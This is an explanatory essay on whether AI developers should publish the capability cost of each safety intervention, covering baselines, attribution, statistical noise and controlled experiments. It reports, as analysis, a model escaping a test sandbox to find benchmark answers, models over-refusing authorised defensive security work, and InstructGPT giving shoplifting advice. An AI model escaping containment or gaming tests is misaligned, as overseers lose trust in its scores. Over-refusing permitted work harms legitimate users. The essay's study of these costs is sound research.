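# Should AI labs publish the capability cost of each safety intervention?

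## Safety interventions, system cards and the proposal to publish costs

A safety intervention is a change an AI developer makes to a model's training data, training, surrounding software or access rules to reduce harm. Most of the debate concerns large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many interventions make these models somewhat worse at legitimate work as well as dangerous work. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about making nerve agents may also refuse to tell a toxicology student how these agents affect the body. The capability cost of an intervention is how much worse the system performs at useful tasks than it would without the intervention. People who want safer AI can reasonably disagree about whether developers should publish this cost for each intervention separately.

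Much of the disagreement over publishing capability costs comes from the variety of people who would read them. Suppose a developer reports that its filter on biology questions lowers a model's score on drug-discovery tasks from 80 to 60. A pharmaceutical company can use that figure to choose another product or to ask for an exemption. A regulator can use it to judge whether the filter is too blunt, or whether a competitor is exaggerating when it says that such filters reduce capability too much. The competitor learns roughly how much its own model would gain in drug discovery by leaving the filter out. Somebody who wants to misuse the model learns that it still has the biology knowledge, so trying to bypass the filter could be worthwhile.

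Descriptions of safeguards raise a similar worry even without cost figures. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, points out that disclosure helps well-meaning users find models with good protections and also helps offenders find models without them. A capability cost figure would still give offenders a clue, but a less direct one, since a safeguard that greatly reduces capability can be easy to get round and one that barely reduces it can be sturdy.

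### Where an intervention can act

Developers can intervene at four points, starting with the training data. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A developer can filter that text beforehand, for example by removing papers that give laboratory protocols for making a virus spread more easily. Filtering limits what users can extract from the model, even if they get past every other protection, but it may also remove virology knowledge that a vaccine researcher would want. Some filtering proposals go well beyond weapons. A 2023 post listed on *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for removing research on machine learning and on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). That would presumably make a model less able to help researchers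 in those fields. Developers can also add text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes mixing synthetic documents into the training data to improve a model's alignment, which appears to have a marginal effect on general capabilities.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to shape how it behaves. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters consistently prefer a refusal when a user asks for help tracking an ex-partner's phone, the model learns to refuse. This may also lead to over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests, such as one from a user who has lost their own phone.

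The capability cost of safety is hard to isolate in RLHF because the same procedure teaches a model to refuse requests, follow instructions and hold a conversation. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on LessWrong, relies heavily on this overlap. It argues that RLHF made models both less toxic and better at tasks, and that the leading labs adopted it because they could not compete otherwise. But few customers would want a model without any RLHF, and using one as the baseline could make safety appear to have no capability cost, or even to improve capability. A fairer comparison would leave out only the refusal training.

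Other protections act while people use the model, without changing the model itself. A safety classifier is a separate detector that screens requests, answers or both. When it flags something, the system can block the exchange or fall back by passing the request to a less capable model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, chose fallback for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's answers) go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch, explains that users see a message when the weaker model is answering. A security engineer testing her own company's server may therefore get a reply, but a worse one than Fable 5 could have given.

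A developer can also restrict who gets a model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5, on the same underlying model but with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation says that only organisations that have passed one of the company's verification programmes can use Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that an earlier Mythos model went to selected partners in April 2026, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Anthropic kept the arrangement for the 5.1 versions that September, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). An access limit does not lower the model's score on any test, but it disadvantages people without access, such as a small, honest security firm that has not passed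 verification.

### From model cards to system cards

The obvious place to publish capability costs is the document that developers already release with a new model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. The main concern was bias. Researchers had shown that commercial face recognition made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women, and these faults were discovered only after the systems were in use. Electronic components came with datasheets showing their performance under different test conditions, but machine-learning models had nothing comparable.

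A model card would give the model's developer and version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data and metrics used to evaluate it, and separate results for different groups, such as people of different ages or skin types. The paper included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

Mitchell and colleagues also listed the people who might read a card, including organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and rival developers comparing the model with others in the same field. The paper treats the needs of all these readers as reasons to publish. The list doesn't include attackers, which was reasonable for a smile detector. To protect commercial secrets, the paper allows a card to omit proprietary training techniques. That exemption would limit disclosure more if the card had to list safety interventions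 and the capability lost to each.

Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. This is some evidence that documentation affects which models people choose, though downloading a model from a public repository is very different from a bank deciding to buy one.

At the largest developers, the card has become a much more substantial document. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces the change through release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 helped set the pattern. It described the dangers the company had found and what it had done about them, including changes to the model, changes to the product around it and work with outside experts. It is called a "system" card because it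 covers the model together with its protections. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. Google DeepMind divides the material for Gemini 3 Pro between a short model card and a separate safety report, and Meta publishes what it calls a Safety & Preparedness Report.

The developer writes all of these documents about its own product. Samadi finds that the evidence most important to a release decision can still stay inside the company, so outsiders can read the conclusion but cannot retrace it. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents the two as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, a layout that would suit a comparison of capability costs.

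### The alignment tax

Researchers used the term *alignment tax* for the cost of safety before any of these system cards existed. Wiktionary traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI system that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is as competent as possible. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

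Yudkowsky focused mainly on time. His *Aligning adds time* (2017) proposes that a careful project to build advanced AI would take longer than one that cut every corner, by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less. Much of the support is analogy. For example, Yudkowsky observes that rockets would be far cheaper if it did not matter whether they exploded.

The term "alignment tax" now covers extra developer time, extra computing power and weaker performance, according to LessWrong. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to skip alignment, to a total loss of performance, which makes the aligned system unusable. Recent technical papers use the term more narrowly. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) starts from the common idea of the tax as the capability cost of making an AI system safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a stricter definition, the capability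 a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target. Fixing the target matters because a developer can often reduce this loss by accepting less safety.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two responses to the tax that Christiano distinguished. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate so that they accept it together. The other is to reduce it through research that brings the performance of safe methods closer to that of unsafe ones. Getting developers to accept the tax is hard. Precautions may look well worthwhile in hindsight, but *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that beforehand a company is more conscious of the faster rival and of the chance that the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

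Publishing the capability loss from each safety intervention could help researchers reduce it, since they need to know which safeguard causes it. *Alignment Pretraining* also notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its alignment tax, or capability loss, is low, so a public list of measured losses might help low-tax techniques spread. But a company whose safeguards greatly reduce capability would be revealing this to its customers. In a 2022 passage quoted by Wiktionary, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that an alignment tax gives people an incentive to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

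### What developers would publish

Under the full proposal, developers would publish a released system's performance on the same tests with and without each safety intervention. A model with filtered training data, refusal training and a runtime classifier would come with three such comparisons, and a reader could see which intervention accounts for most of the loss in performance on, say, medical questions. The comparison is much easier to make for a classifier than for data filtering, because the developer can switch off the classifier and run the tests again. To measure the effect of data filtering, the developer has to train another model on the unfiltered data or rely on an estimate from smaller models.

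A developer unwilling to publish a figure for each safeguard could publish one total for all of them, comparing the released system with a version that has none. Buyers would learn how much capability the safeguards remove together, but researchers would not learn which safeguard most needs improving, nor would attackers learn which one holds back the most capability.

A lab could instead publish only its over-refusal rates, or how often the system refuses harmless requests. This is the easiest version to carry out because it needs no unprotected model for comparison, but it misses every loss that doesn't appear as a refusal. A model trained on filtered data may answer the vaccine researcher but get the virology wrong, and a system with fallback may never refuse.

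The developer could instead give the full set of figures in confidence to an outside body, such as a government institute that tests AI models. This would inform the regulator and keep the figures from rivals and attackers, but it would also keep them from buyers.

Nobody appears to have made the full proposal in print as of December 2026, though it is simple enough that a blog post or a response to a government consultation may well contain it. The closest published proposal is *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a position paper by Dillon Bowen, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy. It calls for companies to report tests of dangerous capabilities and of refusals from both before and after safeguards are applied, with confidential disclosure to government bodies. The "before" tests can use a helpful-only model, an internal version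 without the training or safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Both sets of results are necessary because a low score on weapons questions could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but refuses to share it. In the second case, safety depends on how well the safeguards hold.

Bowen and colleagues already recommend comparing how dangerous a model is with and without safeguards. But a company could follow all their recommendations, show that its safeguards had cut the model's success on weapons questions almost to nothing, and never report how many ordinary chemistry questions the same safeguards had blocked.

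## What counts as a capability cost and how it is measured

On any given test, the capability cost of a safety intervention is a subtraction:

capability cost = score without the intervention − score with the intervention

If a model solves 80 of 100 chemistry tasks without its safeguards and 76 with them, the capability cost of the safeguards is four points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax this way, as a pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score after safety training.

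How much a four-point drop in score matters depends on the starting score. A fall from 80 to 76 percent raises the number of failures per 100 tasks by a fifth, from 20 to 24, while a fall from 98 to 94 percent triples it, from two to six. A customer who has to find and repair each failure will notice the second fall much more, which is a reason to publish both scores and not only the difference.

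The subtraction isolates the intervention's effect only if the two systems are otherwise identical. This is hard to arrange because "without the intervention" can describe several different systems.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a released system has both refusal training and a safety classifier and solves 76% of a set of chemistry tasks. The table gives invented scores for four systems that its developer might use as the baseline.

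| Baseline | Baseline score | Apparent cost of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 45 | −31 |
| Helpful-only model | 80 | 4 |
| Final model without its classifier | 78 | 2 |
| Previous release | 70 | −6 |

Depending on the row, safety costs four points, costs two points or improves the model enormously.

The pretrained model is the easiest baseline to misread. It hasn't yet been trained to answer questions, so it may respond to a chemistry problem by writing more chemistry problems. Nearly all of the 31-point improvement would come from ordinary training in following instructions. Although Sun and colleagues put a pretrained model in their formula, they run their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follow instructions. These models are a sensible baseline for measuring the effect of further safety training, but using them leaves out the capability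 cost of any safety training their developers had already done.

A helpful-only model has the instruction training but not the refusals, so it is the best of the four baselines for measuring the combined capability cost of refusal training and classifiers. Comparing against it still misses the cost of anything the developer did earlier. If the developer filtered virology papers out of the pretraining data, both models lack that knowledge, so subtracting one score from the other gives the filter a capability cost of zero.

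The final model without its classifier is the easiest baseline to obtain. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, used models in a similar form when it compared American closed models with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. Comparing these versions with the public ones, which have the safeguards on, would show the capability cost of the system-level safeguards, but not of refusal training, which both versions have.

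The previous release is usually a poor baseline, because a developer changes many things between releases. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an example. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anybody run or modify it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives three scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material left in solved 90.5%. Comparing the released model only with Kimi K3 would show a large gain and miss the 9.5-point reduction from the removal.

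Removing the hacking data lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking score by 9.5 points compared with a version trained with the data included. That version is the proper baseline because it had the same extra training as K3.1 Pro, which Kimi's launch post describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training. With Kimi K3 as the baseline, the removal would appear to have raised the score by almost 48 points, because the comparison would also include the effect of the extra training.

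### Costs that a test score misses

A safety intervention can also take up a developer's money and time. Jan Leike, then working on safety at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release.

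Leike made a rough guess that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote his post, OpenAI could do it in about three, because it could reuse much of the code and data. Those figures are years old, but they show why the different alignment taxes should be measured separately. A company can reuse its rating software for the next model and spread the expense over both, but worse answers affect customers for as long as they use the model.

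Only the performance tax is a capability cost, and users can experience it in several ways. One is that the model can no longer do a task it could do before. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and an adjustment that makes refusals more likely can impair arithmetic or coding if those skills depend on the same parameters. Sun and colleagues treat this interference as one important source of the alignment tax. They also list other possible sources, including badly calibrated refusals and tests that are sensitive to small changes.

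With over-refusal, the model still has the skill but declines to use it. Most tests score refusals and wrong answers both as zero, so the developer has to count refusals separately. If three of the four lost chemistry tasks were refusals and one was a mistake, the model's knowledge is largely intact, and the remedy is mostly to adjust when it refuses. A coding test with no security tasks will show no loss at all from a model that refuses security work. Even if 1% of the tasks concern security and the model refuses 40% of those, the overall score falls by at most 0.4 points, though a security team would find the product close to useless.

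Safeguards can also make a system slower or more expensive to run without changing any of its answers. Sun and colleagues note that external guards, which check a model's output, always add delay. A delay of half a second per call hardly matters to somebody asking one question, but a coding agent that calls the model 300 times in a row would finish two and a half minutes later.

Leike proposed converting lost performance into computing power, which makes the loss easier to price. The tax is the extra computing the safer model needs at the time of use to regain the old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike gives the tax as 40%, but the arithmetic comes to 30%, because a tenth of the tasks use four times the normal computing and the rest use the normal amount, for a total of 1.3 times.

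This conversion works for a model that has become a little less reliable. It doesn't work for refusals, since a classifier that blocks a toxicology question will probably block it on the fourth attempt too. It also doesn't work when the developer has removed the relevant knowledge. And with a fallback arrangement like Claude Fable 5's, the score combines results from two models.

### Intended reductions and collateral costs

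Developers intend some of the performance losses that a safety intervention causes, such as a model becoming worse at designing nerve agents. If the model also becomes worse at designing pesticides, that loss is a collateral cost. The subtraction is the same for both losses and only the tasks differ, so a developer needs to run the comparison on both dangerous and legitimate tasks.

Moonshot's 9.5-point reduction looks intended. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the compiled program. It then has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. Moonshot removed security-related data at two stages of training and kept general coding tasks. To measure the collateral capability cost, the company would test the same two versions on ordinary programming work and calculate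 the difference in their scores.

However, security staff also write working exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious so that the people responsible will fix it. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review. For those teams, the loss of 9.5 points is a collateral cost, so whether the loss is regrettable depends on who would have used the skill.

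*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines the defenders' side of this problem. It tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt therefore came from someone doing authorised defensive work.

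The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, including 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused none of those about reading logs. A defender who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart needs the same vocabulary as someone writing it, but the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

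The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised and 11.6% of those in which they did not. Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when making riskier requests, so Campbell and colleagues reworded the prompts to remove it. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers also claim to be authorised, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. Whatever the reason, mentioning authorisation increased the collateral cost, even though this information distinguishes a collateral cost from an intended reduction.

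These refusal rates are not quite capability costs, because Campbell and colleagues did not test the same models without safety training. They also counted vague answers with no usable detail as refusals, and a model might give a vague answer because it lacks the knowledge to give a better one. Current models may behave quite differently. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that a developer could sort security tasks into dangerous and legitimate ones by reading them.

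A developer could report costs more honestly by putting dual-use tasks in a third group with its own figure. It would assign tasks to the groups before running the tests, because after seeing the results it would be tempted to call every large loss intended. Readers could then decide how to count the dual-use figure, and a bank's security team might well count it differently from a government worried about attacks on hospitals.

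### When safety training makes a model more useful

The capability cost can be negative, meaning the model does better with the intervention than without it. Leike reports that alignment training sometimes raised scores on several standard tests. Most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size. In one comparison, people on average preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompts included worked examples.

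Some safety interventions could plausibly improve capability. For example, rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning, instead of only for the final answer, could make the reasoning easier for people to check and also more often correct. If such improvements are common, much of the worry about publishing capability costs disappears, because a company would be glad to announce that its safety work had improved the product, and its competitors would copy the work out of self-interest.

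The InstructGPT comparison is weak evidence for this because its baseline is a pretrained model, and people preferred InstructGPT largely because it did what they asked. Leike adds that the result does not account for content restrictions, which may also reduce capability.

When a model cheats on a benchmark, training it not to cheat can look like a loss of capability. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and found a benchmark's answers online. Training that stopped this behaviour would lower the model's score on that benchmark without making it worse at the work. Scoring rules can prevent this error. On one test of financial analysis, Maier notes, Moonshot gave zero to competitors' runs that had looked up the reference answers. If the same rule were applied to a model before and after it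 was trained not to cheat, the training would no longer appear to reduce its capability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raise a more general objection to claims that safety and capability improve together. They argue that many safety tests largely measure capability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. To check, they gathered the scores of 26 chat models on capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main pattern in a table of numbers, to reduce each model's results to one capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

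A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model. Some of their results were:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
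| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA resemble capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety tests they examined are closely correlated with general capability.

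Suppose a developer reports that a new training method raised its model's TruthfulQA score by five points and its coding score by three, and calls the method a safety intervention with a negative capability cost. The coding gain is real, but it is doubtful that the method improved safety, because anything that makes a model more knowledgeable tends to raise its TruthfulQA score. The claim would be much stronger if the model had also become better at resisting jailbreaks, since that does not generally improve with capability.

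The objection has less force when researchers carefully compare one model with and without an intervention. Ren and colleagues compared models of different sizes from different developers, and a test's scores can track capability across such a group while still measuring something separate within a single model. Their own example is the Brier score, which grades the probabilities a model attaches to its answers. It follows accuracy almost perfectly across models, but it may isolate how well calibrated those probabilities are when researchers compare techniques on one model. But Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a test becomes popular.

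### Dividing the cost between interventions

An intervention's capability cost can depend on which other interventions are already in place, which complicates publishing a cost for each one but not publishing a single total. In the chemistry example, the system scores 80 with neither safeguard, 78 with refusal training alone, 77 with the classifier alone and 76 with both. Together, the safeguards lower the score by four points. Refusal training lowers it by two points if the developer adds it first (from 80 to 78), but by only one if the classifier is already there (from 77 to 76).

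A safeguard's measured capability cost can depend on the order in which safeguards are added, because two safeguards can make a system fail the same task. If refusal training alone causes failures on two of 100 tasks, a classifier alone causes failures on three, and one task is on both lists, the system with both safeguards fails four. The shared failure is counted against whichever safeguard was added first.

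One fair way to divide the total capability cost among safety interventions is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. An intervention's Shapley value is the capability lost when the developer adds it, averaged over every order in which the interventions could be added.

| Order | Cost of refusal training | Cost of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training first | 2 | 2 |
| Classifier first | 1 | 3 |
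| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley value of one intervention among *n* is a weighted sum over every possible set *S* of the others. For each set, the score with *S* and the intervention in place is subtracted from the score with *S* alone, and the difference is multiplied by |*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!. Here |*S*| is the number of interventions in the set, and an exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number. This weight is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the interventions in *S* come before the one being measured.

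Shapley values add up to the total cost, here four points, which makes them convenient for a published table. But they don't predict the effect of changing the system. Removing refusal training from the finished system would gain one point, not 1.5. A developer deciding which safeguard to relax needs the cost of each one when added last. Those costs are one and two points, so a reader who added them up would wrongly put the total cost of safety at three. All of these figures can be calculated from the four original scores, and I would rather see a company publish those than any summary of them.

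Each intervention can be on or off, so *n* interventions give 2^*n* configurations to score: four for two interventions, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Classifiers that only block finished answers add little work, because the developer can save the model's answers once and work out afterwards which ones each classifier would have stopped. Refusal training needs a new round of training for each combination, and data filtering needs a second pretrained model. A developer that only wants the capability cost of each intervention when added last needs *n* + 1 configurations, or six for five interventions.

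Even 2^*n* versions may be too few, because the order in which interventions are applied can also affect the finished model. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tested combinations of editing facts in a model, making it unlearn material, and compressing it to run with fewer resources. The interventions interfered with one another, and changing their order substantially altered the results. Testing every combination of five interventions in every order would require 326 versions. It is more practical to keep the order the developer used and vary only which interventions are included.

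### Telling a small cost from noise

A one-point drop in capability is also hard to detect. Language models' answers to the same question vary between runs, and any test contains only a sample of the tasks people care about. Suppose two versions of a model each solve about 80% of tasks, and the developer tests each on its own set of 500. The standard error of each score, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points.

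A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the developer measured a capability cost of four points, the interval would run from roughly −1 to 9. The whole cost in the chemistry example could therefore be due to chance, and it would not be useful to split it into 1.5 and 2.5 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks a test needs. In its simplest form, it is:

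*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect, and the variance measures how much the difference between the two versions varies from task to task. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. With separate sets of tasks, the variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so detecting a capability cost of half a percentage point (0.005) takes about 100,000 tasks per version. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair, has 500 tasks.

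Running both versions of a model on the same tasks makes the difference in their scores less noisy, because tasks that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other. Only tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails add noise. Two unrelated models that each solve 80% of tasks would disagree on 32% of them. If two versions of the same model disagree on only 10%, the standard error of the difference on 500 tasks falls from 2.5 points to 1.4, and detecting a half-point drop takes about 31,000 tasks.

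That may be optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models are tested on the same tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is typically close to the variance of a single model's score, which here is 0.16. At that variance, the developer would still need about 50,000 tasks. Averaging several answers to each task reduces the remaining noise, much of which comes from models answering the same question differently each time.

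Wang compares two training runs that began from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated showed no meaningful difference. Comparing them task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive, and averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, which is convincing. The noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth as large as the noise from the model's varying answers to each task. If a safety intervention had the same ratio, collecting 36 answers per task would reduce the 50,000 tasks needed to about 2,700. This would save work on writing tasks but not the expense of running them, because the model would have to produce nearly 100,000 answers.

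Published error bars are often too small. Miller found that the correct standard error could be three times the usual one when a test has several questions about the same passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. Many researchers leave out error bars. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

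A simple safeguard is to test the same version of a model twice and subtract the scores. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. *evalci* (2026) notes that this noise can exceed the reported gap between two different models. For data filtering, the equivalent check is to train the model twice with the same recipe, because Wang found that random variation in training can produce larger differences than the usual statistics would predict.

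Noise also makes it easy to claim that a safeguard has no capability cost. If a developer tests two versions on 500 separate tasks each and their scores are identical, the confidence interval for the difference still runs from about −5 to 5 points, so a substantial loss is possible. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses equivalence testing, a stricter method in which researchers decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as negligible. To claim that a classifier lowers scores by less than one point, a developer would have to show that the plausible range of losses lies entirely below one point.

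## What controlled experiments find about the cost of safety training

Experiments that compare a model with and without one safety intervention have found capability losses ranging from zero to about half of the model's score. Most of these experiments use small open models, and some of the largest losses come from training recipes that a commercial developer would probably not use.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining fix

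*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The training made the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, much worse at some public language tests. On SQuADv2, which asks questions about a short passage, its score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 out of 100.

The training did little to preserve such skills. OpenAI trained the model on prompts from its customers, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and a reward model predicted how much human raters would like each answer. A change that improved the writing but damaged reading comprehension would still have raised the reward.

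OpenAI's fix was to continue the old training alongside the new. Each update had four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of customers' prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. The training software works out how to adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.
3. The software draws random passages from GPT-3's original training data, eight for every prompt answered, and works out how to adjust the parameters to predict those passages better.
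4. It multiplies this second adjustment by 27.8, adds it to the first and applies the total.

In symbols, the training maximises:

average of [*r* − *β* log(*π*/*π*₀)] + *γ* × average of log *π*(old text)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, *π* is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and *π*₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The constant *β* (0.02) weights the drift penalty, and *γ* (27.8) weights the old training data. If an adjustment pleases raters but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, its effects on the objective now partly cancel.

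The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter model when each test question came with a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading that needs counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

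A stronger drift penalty worked much less well. On the smallest version of the model, Ouyang and colleagues raised *β* to 100 times its usual value and still could not recover the lost scores. The penalty presumably limits useful changes as much as harmful ones, whereas the old text specifically protects old skills.

The fix roughly doubled the length of the reinforcement learning, but this stage still used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI therefore avoided a large loss of performance with little extra computing.

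The recovery was much weaker on some tests when the prompt included no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RLHF model 13.1 and the fixed model only 15.2. A model trained to imitate people's written answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 15.8, so most of the loss may have come from the imitation stage.

The InstructGPT experiment is seriously limited as evidence about safety training because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness and left refusals for later work. In one published example, InstructGPT gives advice on stealing from a grocery shop. The measured capability loss comes mostly from turning a text predictor into an assistant.

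### Refusal training on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested training that was much more clearly about safety. They used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its reasoning training had raised its average on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8 to 63.4, but had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 17% to 60%.

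Huang and colleagues then trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions, going through them five times. They compared the DirectRefusal dataset, which answers every question with the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, with SafeChain, which gives long reasoning before each response.

| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
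| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal reduced the average by 31 points, leaving the model worse than it had been before its reasoning training. The DirectRefusal training took only ten minutes on eight high-end GPUs. The average probably fell because the model, after thousands of repetitions of one short thought, stopped working through problems, including mathematics problems.

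After training on SafeChain, the model lost only seven points but still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test questions. Because the two datasets produced different amounts of safety, their capability losses are not directly comparable. Some of the losses on individual benchmarks also rest on only a few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point loss there after SafeChain training is a difference of three problems.

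Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other reasoning models, using GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After SafeChain training, a DeepSeek model lost only one point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. LIMO32B lost eight points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain's examples came from another DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on text similar to a model's own output does less damage.

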